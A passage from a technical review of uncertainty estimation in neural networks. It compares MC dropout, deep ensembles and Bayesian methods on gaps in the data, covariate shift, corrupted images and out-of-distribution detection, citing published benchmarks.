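The locations of the points are a more serious problem. The exact posterior in this regression has a single smooth peak, but MC dropout always produces several separate peaks, one at the learned weights and the others at copies of them with some weights set to zero. When training changes the learned weights, the other peaks move with them. The distance between peaks therefore depends on how large the weights are, not on how tightly the data constrain them.

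Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest instead that MC dropout changes the model by adding a prior that switches weights off at random. Each pass samples the switches from that prior, which the data never update. If this is right, it would explain why the variance formula doesn't include the number of examples.

### Gaps between clusters of data

A poor approximation to the posterior over weights might still give good predictions, so *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) examines which patterns of output variance MC dropout can produce. It proves a limit for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a real-valued output, where dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs. For every choice of weights and dropout rate, the variance of such a network is a convex function of the input. Along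 a straight line between two points, the variance therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at the ends, so if it is small at two clusters of training data, it must also be small everywhere between them.

The proof extends the formula for the linear unit, with hidden units in place of the inputs:

Var(f(x)) = Σₖ Var(wₖ) · ReLU(aₖ(x))² + Var(b)

Each aₖ(x) is a linear function of the input, wₖ is a random output weight and b is the output bias. The variance is a weighted sum of squared ReLUs, with no negative weights. Each squared ReLU is convex, because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so the variance is convex too. For example, a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), output weights of 1 and a keep probability of 0.9 has a rescaled variance of x²/9. If the training data lie at −1 and 1, the variance is 0.11 at those points and zero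 halfway between them, where there are no training data.

Deeper networks escape this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs can, with suitable weights, approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. This result is false at any depth if inputs are also dropped. In networks with one hidden layer, dropping inputs weakens the limit to a bound on the variance at the origin.

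The positive theorem shows that good weights exist, but training still has to find them. To test whether it does, Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of training points in a plane and measured the variance along the line joining them. Their first reference was the Gaussian process that a very wide Bayesian network approaches. Their second was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to sample weights from the posterior, which they ran on networks with one or two hidden layers. The references agreed closely, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. MC dropout's standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not fix this. Even when they started training the approximate posterior from weights that already gave a suitable variance, the extra uncertainty between the clusters disappeared. They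 concluded that the training objective was at least partly responsible.

They also measured a practical cost, using 11,934 records from ship engines with 14 inputs each. A model started with five labelled examples and then requested 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest variance. The table compares its test error (RMSE) with that of the same model given random examples:

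| Hidden layers | MC dropout, chosen | MC dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about two-thirds. It tripled MC dropout's error in the network with one hidden layer and made little difference in the deeper networks. MC dropout kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its variance there did not fall. The linear formula predicts this behavior.

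In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found the same flat spread in networks that the negative theorem does not cover. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and of a sampled Bayesian neural network widened inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the uncertainty of MC dropout stayed nearly constant throughout. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, MC dropout's predictions inside the hole were badly wrong, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

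Combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random seeds restored the widening. The shape came even closer to the Bayesian models when Djupskås and colleagues trained the networks without dropout, which suggests that the widening came from differences between the trained networks and not from dropout. Combining seeds requires training several networks, and a large part of MC dropout's appeal was that it avoided this. Djupskås and colleagues tested simple problems with one dropout rate, and they write that further experiments are necessary before fully rejecting the method.

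### Why the carbon dioxide band widened

The uncertainty band did widen away from the data in Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, but those networks were predicting values well past the end of the series. There, a ReLU network's hidden activations generally keep growing, and so does the spread. The other experiment tested a gap with data on both sides, where there is no general reason for the activations, and therefore the spread, to be larger than they are at the data.

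The same reasoning explains the bounded band of the TanH networks. *Deep Insights* likewise reports that the shape of the uncertainty depends heavily on the type of unit and the prior, and apparently less on whether the noise comes from dropout or another source.

This explanation is incomplete, though. Gal and Ghahramani's large ReLU networks became somewhat more uncertain inside the gaps in the solar irradiance record, while the spread of Djupskås and colleagues' small networks did not widen markedly even past the ends of their data. The experiments differ in network size, dropout rate and target function as well as in where the test inputs lie, and none varied these factors one at a time. *Deep Insights* recommends large models for uncertainty estimates because they can explain the data in more ways, which may account for part of the difference.

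### Larger spread, higher confidence

In classification, even a growing spread may be useless. Suppose the linear unit with weights of (1, 1) produces a two-class classifier's score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. At the input (1, 1), the average probability over all dropout choices is 0.87. At (10, 10), the variance of the score is 100 times higher, but the average probability is 0.995. Nearly all the scores there lie far above zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so their spread barely affects the probability.

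In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two well-separated clusters of points, one per class. MC dropout's predictive entropy was high only near the boundary between the classes and low in many regions far from any training point. The main result held across different dropout rates, with up to 10,000 units and up to four hidden layers. A Gaussian process, which compares each new input directly with the training inputs, gave high uncertainty far from both clusters. Liu and colleagues proved that the Gaussian process's prediction approaches even odds when the new input's similarity to every training input is close to zero.

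They repeated the test on images, training models only on the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They then blended an image of each digit and continued past either end of the blend, which produces exaggerated, unnatural images. All the methods were uncertain about the half-and-half blends, but only the Gaussian process was uncertain about the images beyond the ends. It had some advantage because it used 20 features from a previously trained network instead of raw pixels.

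MC dropout did much better on real digits from the missing classes. Its average entropy was between 0.33 and 0.50 for the digits 2 to 9, compared with 0.04 for 0 and 0.02 for 1. Liu and colleagues give no matching figures for a single network, so it is unclear how much of the higher entropy came from the stochastic passes. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and showed it CIFAR-100 images, MC dropout reduced the number of confident answers, but the network still answered confidently on many images.

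These results are for predictive entropy, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. But they still show that MC dropout can detect some unfamiliar inputs and miss others, depending on where the inputs fall relative to the class boundary.

### Would a more exact posterior help?

Dropout does not fully explain the failure on the exaggerated digits, because Liu and colleagues also trained two Bayesian networks, one with a variational method and one with HMC, and both made confident predictions there too. If MC dropout's only fault were that it approximates the posterior badly, a nearly exact posterior should do better under distribution shift, but the evidence for this is mixed so far.

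*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with deep ensembles using 20-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10. HMC was better at detecting out-of-distribution images from SVHN and CIFAR-100, but deep ensembles were consistently more robust on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why an HMC average can be less accurate than a single network under covariate shift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between input and label intact, as with a blurred photograph of a cat. On clean images, the HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network with ordinary training. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network.

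In their explanation, the problem comes from pixels that never vary in training, such as the corners of MNIST images, which are always black and have a value of zero. A first-layer weight attached to a corner pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data carry no information about it, and its exact posterior is the same as its prior. Each network sampled from this posterior therefore has a random weight there. When noise brightens the corner of a test image, the random weights disturb the rest of the network. Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set, which is common in natural images because neighboring pixels are similar.

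Izmailov and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. On foggy and brightened digits, one version of the Bayesian average was no more accurate than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian average became more robust with a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in the directions where the training images do not vary. Changing the prior can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy without making the inference less exact.

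With MC dropout, as in ordinary training, weight decay brings the unused weights on such pixels close to zero. By the formula for the linear unit, a brightened corner pixel then contributes w²x² ≈ 0 to the spread. Noise in the corner barely affects the prediction, but it also adds almost nothing to the uncertainty that could warn a user that the image is unusual.

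## How do deep ensembles work, and why do their members disagree more?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a simple, "non-Bayesian" alternative to methods such as MC dropout. A deep ensemble relies entirely on differences between separately trained networks. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different random seeds, the ensemble's uncertainty widened in gaps where MC dropout's spread had stayed flat.

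### The recipe

For a classifier, the steps are:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual loss, NLL, already is one.
2. Give M networks of the same design different random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Average the M sets of predicted probabilities.

Regression needs one more change. An ordinary regression network outputs a single number and minimizes squared error, so it gives no estimate of its own error. Each member of a deep ensemble instead outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimizes the NLL of a normal distribution:

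½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + constant

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a given error but increases the first term. The ensemble's prediction has the mean and variance of an equal mixture of its members:

μ* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ*)²

The first part of σ*² is the average noise estimate, and the second is the disagreement between members. If two members predict means of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.

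Disagreement between ensemble members can, on its own, greatly understate uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error to predict the release years of songs. When they computed 80% intervals using only the variance between the networks' predictions, the intervals contained about 20% of the test observations.

Older ensemble methods often used bagging, which trains each member on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. The chance of never drawing a particular example is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging is useful for models that always reach the same solution from the same data. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different initial weights, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

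They also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly altered copies of the training examples:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The alteration moves every input value by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. This improved results on MNIST digits, but its benefit on SVHN house numbers shrank as the ensemble grew, and it did not significantly improve regression results. It is optional, and many later researchers leave it out.

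### The first comparison with MC dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same ten regression datasets as Gal and Ghahramani and copied the MC dropout scores from Gal and Ghahramani's paper. Five-member ensembles had a lower NLL on eight datasets, while MC dropout had a lower RMSE on eight. The table shows results for five of the datasets and includes a single network that outputs its own variance. Lower scores are better.

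| Dataset | RMSE, MC dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, MC dropout | NLL, single network with variance | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete Strength | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy Efficiency | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Naval Propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Protein Structure | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

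The NLL differences between the ensemble and MC dropout on the Boston and concrete data are much smaller than the variation between test splits. On the naval data, the ensemble's large advantage doesn't come from having several members, because the single network did just as well. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks used one noise level for every input, whereas the ensemble's networks could vary it, so these tables compare two noise models as well as two sources of spread. On the energy data, letting the noise level vary accounts for 0.38 of the 0.61 improvement over MC dropout.

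The classification tests are a fairer comparison, because a classifier's probabilities already vary with the input. On MNIST and SVHN, ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier scores than MC dropout when the number of stochastic passes matched the number of ensemble members.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then tested the MNIST networks on images of letters, which belong to none of the ten digit classes. Adding members raised the ensemble's predictive entropy on letters much faster than adding passes raised MC dropout's. Many letters still had an entropy near zero under MC dropout, meaning that the averaged prediction assigned almost all the probability to one digit. Networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern.

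In another test, on a mixture of digits and letters, the researchers kept only predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. The ensemble was considerably more accurate than MC dropout, whose accuracy was low even at high thresholds. They presented these results as graphs without an AUROC, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with later work. The MNIST dropout networks used a fixed rate of 0.1, which did better than 0.5, but the researchers did not fit the rate to the data the way concrete dropout does.

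The ImageNet experiment, which used over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, tested only ensembles. NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, so going from one network to five gave nearly 90% of the improvement from using ten.

### What a different start changes

The linear unit from the discussion of dropout shows how separate training can produce uncertainty where the training data doesn't determine the output. The unit's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and every training example has the input (2, 2). Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two inputs are equal. Training therefore fits the sum w₁ + w₂ to the data but leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ at its random starting value.

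Suppose the starting weights each have a variance of 1. After training, all members give the same output at (1, 1), because it depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. At (1, −1) the output is w₁ − w₂, and its variance across members is 2. This matches the exact Bayesian variance there, which dropout greatly underestimated.

The result depends on training without weight decay. Weight decay would gradually shrink w₁ − w₂ to zero in every member, removing their disagreement at (1, −1). A linear unit with weight decay has only one best solution, and training reaches it from any starting weights. Deep networks have many good solutions, so members with different starting weights can still reach different ones.

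Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether those solutions are different functions. They compared predictions as well as weights, because two networks can have very different weights and still make the same predictions, for example if one is a copy of the other with its hidden units in a different order.

Fort and colleagues score diversity as the share of test images on which a second network and a reference network predict different labels, divided by the second network's error rate. They divide by the error rate because less accurate networks tend to differ on more images. They also derived two idealized limits for the score. Suppose the reference network is 90% accurate on ten classes and the second is 85% accurate. If the second network's predictions are the reference network's with some labels changed at random, the two differ on 5.6% of images, and the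 score is 0.056/0.15 = 0.38. If their errors are unrelated, they differ on 23.3% of images, and the score is 1.56.

Fort and colleagues sampled functions with dropout by randomly dropping units from a trained network and recording its predictions. They repeated this with many randomly chosen keep probabilities. They also sampled weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last steps of training, and moved the trained weights in random directions.

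In tests on CIFAR-10 with three network architectures, whose accuracies were about 64%, 71% and 90%, independently trained networks were both more diverse and more accurate than samples drawn around one solution, including dropout samples. Those samples became more diverse mainly by becoming less accurate. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks, and sampling around one solution showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The independently trained networks were still less diverse than they would have been if their errors were unrelated.

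Ordinary MC dropout keeps the rate used in training, and this procedure does not, so the comparison is better evidence about the neighborhood of a trained network than about a well-tuned dropout model. The result is still consistent with Le Folgoc and colleagues' criticism that every dropout pass depends on the same learned weights.

Fort and colleagues also separated the effects of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both made the final networks differ, but the starting weights mattered more.

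As the CIFAR-10 images became more corrupted, the gap widened between the disagreement among independent networks and the smaller disagreement among samples around one solution. On out-of-distribution images from SVHN, the Jensen-Shannon divergence among five independent networks was 0.384, compared with 0.155 for samples taken in random directions, 0.153 for networks saved at different points in one training run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for samples from the two normal distributions. Fort and colleagues list no SVHN value for dropout.

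### What averaging does to overconfidence

Suppose a two-class model receives an image of class B, and most of its predictions favor class A. The table compares five dropout passes that nearly agree with five ensemble members that conflict:

| | Similar passes | Conflicting members |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A | 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Average probability of A | 0.98 | 0.60 |
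| Average NLL of the separate predictions | 3.97 | 2.36 |
| NLL of the average prediction | 3.91 | 0.91 |

Both models still give the wrong answer, but only the second is no longer overconfident. When all the predictions favor the same class, the confidence of their average equals the average of their confidences. It falls below that level only when some predictions favor a different class, so adding more passes like those in the first column would not lower the confidence.

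The NLL of an averaged prediction is never worse than the average NLL of the separate predictions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasts, calls this perhaps their most important property. It also holds for dropout passes, but averaging improves the NLL very little when the predictions are nearly identical. Conflict is not always useful, though. If the image had belonged to class A, the conflicting members would have had an NLL of 0.52, compared with 0.02 for the similar passes.

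### Are ensembles approximately Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguished deep ensembles from Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages over several only because the data have not yet identified which one. An ensemble combines models into a more powerful model, which may help even when no single model is correct.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) rejects this distinction for deep ensembles. All the members have the same design and learn from the same data, so they should settle on one explanation as data accumulate, just as a posterior does. Wilson and Izmailov also argue that Bayesian inference here aims for an accurate average prediction, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. Adding a second set of weights that computes nearly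 the same function as the first changes that average little. Most approximate Bayesian methods take all their samples from around one solution, whereas separate training runs reach several.

One test used a one-dimensional regression problem, with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as a close approximation to the exact Bayesian prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks gave uncertainty similar to HMC's between the clusters of data, where a standard variational method was extremely overconfident. Adding members brought the ensemble's prediction closer to the HMC result, but drawing more samples from the variational method made almost no difference.

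Experiments on image networks also give some support. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that on CIFAR-10, deep ensembles matched HMC's predicted probabilities more closely than two established Bayesian sampling methods did. The ensembles still differed noticeably from HMC and were more confident.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) reply with a theorem in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*. Under simplifying assumptions, a member's chance of reaching a particular local minimum of the loss equals the share of random starts from which training leads there. If 90% of starts lead to a poor minimum, about 90% of members will end there, even if the posterior strongly favors another. Adding members does not correct this. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense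 of the word".

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a training term that pushes members apart, and show that with infinitely many members the ensemble converges to the true posterior. In their one-dimensional test, an ordinary ensemble failed to show the uncertainty between two clusters of data, the opposite of what Wilson and Izmailov had found. The outcome of such a small demonstration evidently depends on the data and the networks.

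Making ensembles more Bayesian has not reliably made them better. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles with two theoretically sounder versions on eight regression datasets, and no method consistently performed best. Their explanation is that a deep network has far more local minima than an ensemble has members, so each member usually stays near its own minimum regardless of the training method.

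Wilson and Izmailov proposed sampling additional weights around each member, and this improved NLL on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets, with ensembles of up to 20 members, in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). In large ensembles, the additional samples slightly improved results on OOD data but generally made predictions on familiar data worse.

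The theorem of Wild and colleagues is a good reason not to treat the members as samples from the posterior. It doesn't contradict Wilson and Izmailov's claim that the members' average prediction can come close to the Bayesian one, because that claim doesn't require the members to be posterior samples. But neither argument shows that ensembles are reliable under distribution shift. Even a nearly exact posterior became much less accurate when Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested it on corrupted images.

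### Members can agree on a strange input

The training loss does not reward members for disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that an ensemble never explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. If its members have learned similar functions, their spread will be narrow even where they are all wrong. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' letter test, for example, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

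D'Angelo and Fortuin list only three things that can lead members to different solutions: the random starting weights, the random order of the training examples, and the number of local minima available. They cite evidence that very large networks are less sensitive to their starting weights, which makes diversity harder to maintain. Members that start from the same pretrained weights lose much of the diversity that random starting weights provide.

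Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that ensemble members barely disagree when they are graph neural networks of a common type. These networks process linked data, such as molecules or road maps, by repeatedly combining each point's information with that of its neighbors. On classification tasks, five-member ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image experiments. The gains were no larger under distribution shift. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble's NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 for a forecast that ignored the input. Vieira and colleagues link the lack of disagreement to the repeated combining, which smooths out differences between neighboring points.

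Even when an ensemble detects unfamiliar images well, disagreement may not be the reason. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five 50-layer networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs of plants from outside those classes. These are the AUROCs for four uncertainty scores:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
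| Disagreement between members | 0.820 |
| Entropy of a single network | 0.896 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's average prediction | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.917 |

Disagreement did worse than a single network's entropy. Strong disagreement requires members to be confident in different answers, but on these photographs each network was often uncertain on its own. Xia and Bouganis attribute the ensemble's advantage to averaging the members' entropies, which cancels some of their detection mistakes because the members miss different images. Disagreement was the best of these scores on one set of images, which its creators had selected because a trained network was confident about them.

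D'Angelo and Fortuin also found mixed results. When ordinary ensembles were trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.975 and entropy 0.958. When they were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, disagreement scored 0.736 and entropy 0.843. Adding a repulsive term raised the best entropy score in the clothing test to 0.971, but no version of it beat the ordinary ensemble's entropy score of 0.843 on SVHN.

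Some researchers directly train members to disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes an earlier method, Agree to Disagree, that trains members to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on unlabelled OOD examples. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) found that ensembles whose members disagreed too little failed to detect OOD inputs, while those whose members also disagreed on familiar inputs raised many false alarms. Agree to Disagree also requires OOD examples before training, and these may look quite different from the inputs that cause problems later.

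## Which method stays better calibrated as inputs are progressively corrupted?

Ensemble members disagree more often than dropout passes do, so averaging their predictions should do more to reduce overconfidence on corrupted inputs. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019, in a benchmark that shaped later comparisons. They concluded that deep ensembles did best on most measures and that MC dropout consistently beat temperature scaling on photographs. Their tables support the conclusion about ensembles fairly well, but MC dropout's results depend much more on the task and the metric.

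They compared seven methods:

- a single network
- the same network with temperature scaling
- MC dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten members
- variational inference, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight
- dropout on the last layer only
- variational inference on the last layer only

MC dropout averaged 128 passes on photographs and advertising data, 300 on handwritten digits and 5 on text, so it averaged far more predictions than the ensemble did on everything except text. The researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate on held-out data from the training distribution, but not for ImageNet.

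### Photographs under 80 kinds of damage

The photograph tests used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Sixteen types of corruption at five strengths gave 80 corrupted copies of each test set. The table shows the median score over those copies and, for ECE, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the copies exceeded. Lower scores are better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
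|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, MC dropout and the ensemble had nearly the same median expected calibration error (ECE), with dropout lower by 0.003, so dropout kept up under moderate corruption. The ensemble was better calibrated under heavier corruption. Its upper-quartile ECE was 0.110, while MC dropout's was 0.174, only slightly better than the 0.180 of a single network with one fitted temperature.

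The NLL scores show the same pattern if the table's quartile labels for CIFAR-10 are swapped. The labels appear to be reversed, since the single network's "25th percentile" (2.356) is larger than its "75th percentile" (0.578). After the swap, the upper-quartile NLL is 1.684 for MC dropout, 1.685 for temperature scaling and 1.543 for the ensemble.

The ensemble was also the most accurate method under corruption, and doubling the width of a single network did not give the same benefit. In 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues closely reproduced the CIFAR-10 results for the single network, MC dropout and the ensemble.

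On ImageNet, MC dropout's median ECE was less than half the single network's, but its Brier score was worse (0.754 against 0.733), and so was its NLL. The text of the 2019 paper does not highlight this difference. All the methods were tested on the same labels, so if dropout was better calibrated, its worse Brier score must come from lower resolution, the part of the score that rewards informative forecasts. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a single network with temperature scaling also had a better Brier score than MC dropout with 128 passes. An untuned dropout rate may partly explain dropout's worse score.

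### Rotated digits and scrambled advertisements

The ranking changed on MNIST, where Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the normal test digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. Its confidence was lower overall, and it made confident mistakes much less often.

Variational inference also did fairly well on CIFAR-10, where its upper-quartile Brier score of 0.604 beat MC dropout's 0.633. But the researchers found the method difficult to get working on ImageNet and on the text model, and it performed very badly on advertising data. They warn that the MNIST ranking does not reflect the ranking on other datasets. This matters because many early arguments for one method or another relied on MNIST.

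The advertising task was to predict whether a user would click on an ad, using 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categorical values with random ones, raising the probability of replacement step by step. A milder version of this shift occurs in real systems as categories appear and disappear over time.

MC dropout overtook the ensemble on Brier score once the probability of replacement passed about 60%. MC dropout also had the lowest median ECE, 0.085. The ensemble's was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097.

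Dropout's lead at severe shift is not very impressive, because it overtook the ensemble in a range where both methods had worse Brier scores than a forecast that ignored the input. At the upper quartile, MC dropout scored 0.393 and the ensemble 0.395. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click would have scored about 0.375.

### Inputs from unknown classes

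Ovadia and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution inputs. They either compared predictive entropy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs or mixed the two and measured how accurate the confident predictions were. They did not report AUROCs.

The text experiment used a small recurrent network trained on posts from 10 of 20 internet newsgroups, then tested on posts from the other 10 and sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods had higher entropy on the unrelated sentences than on the unfamiliar newsgroups, which resemble the training text more closely. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups. MC dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than the single network did, even with five passes.

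A genomics test used classifiers trained on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, and its test data included sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble again did best, followed by MC dropout and then temperature scaling. None was reliable. Even for the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on SVHN house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. A temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar images, so this result isn't evidence of good detection. The ensemble had high entropy on house numbers and high accuracy on photographs. For networks trained on MNIST, most methods produced confident predictions on images of letters.

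### Dropout on the last layer alone

Repeating only the last layer takes much less computation than repeating the whole network, since the earlier layers run just once per image. Gal and Ghahramani's rotated-digit demonstration used last-layer dropout. In the 2019 benchmark, last-layer dropout did little to improve uncertainty estimates under shift.

One reason is that every pass starts from the same features. If blur makes a cat's features look like a dog's, each pass classifies the same dog-like features, and dropping different units can't restore the original ones. Dropout throughout the network, by contrast, changes the features from pass to pass.

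The noise also tends to average out. Suppose 64 units contribute equally to a logit and dropout keeps each with probability 0.9. By the variance formula for a linear unit, the logit's standard deviation is √(0.1 / (0.9 × 64)) of its mean, or about 4%. A logit of 10 would vary by only about 0.4 between passes, which hardly changes a confident prediction. With more units, the variation is smaller. This fits Ovadia and colleagues' finding that extra passes made almost no difference to the last-layer methods.

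The paper's tables only partly support its description of last-layer dropout as worse than the single network on shifted photographs. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout had a slightly worse ECE but a slightly better median Brier score. On ImageNet, it beat the single network on Brier score, NLL and ECE at all three reported quartiles, though usually by small amounts. On unfamiliar text, it was worse, with more confident mistakes than the single network.

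### Later tests with noise

Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, include a direct comparison of five dropout passes with five ensemble members. They added Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel) to CIFAR-10 images at three strengths:

| Noise strength | Accuracy, MC dropout | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, MC dropout | ECE, ensemble | Brier, MC dropout | Brier, ensemble |
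|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.243 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 43.9% | 43.0% | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.756 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 15.9% | 0.263 | 0.266 | 1.012 | 1.045 |

MC dropout was better calibrated at the first two corruption strengths and about equal at the third, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2019 upper quartiles. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues think that training with randomly missing features may make a network more robust to heavy noise, which would explain dropout's higher accuracy. If so, the advantage might not extend to blur or fog. The comparison covers one type of corruption and one random seed, and the researchers used both methods as baselines for their own proposed method.

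At the highest corruption strength, both methods have worse Brier scores than the 0.90 that a model ignoring its input would get with ten classes. Both were right about one time in six, but their average confidence was above 40%, which gives them nearly equal ECEs of about 0.26.

The choice of network can also reverse the ranking. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) tested two classifiers that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings, with four types of added noise. For one classifier, an ensemble of four networks was better calibrated than ten dropout passes, with a mean ECE of 0.314 versus 0.328. For the other, MC dropout was better, with 0.210 versus 0.222. Both rankings held across all types and strengths of noise tested. Switching classifiers changed ECE by about 0.1, several times more than switching uncertainty methods did.

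Ensembles also lose calibration as corruption increases, even where they are the strongest option. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Şuteu and Şerban (2026) measured four-member ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, averaging over 15 types of corruption. With 50-layer networks, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.064 at the mildest corruption to 0.221 at the most severe, while accuracy fell from 68.5% to 35.7%. With a wider network, ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.167. They did not test dropout.

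### Why a fitted temperature stops working

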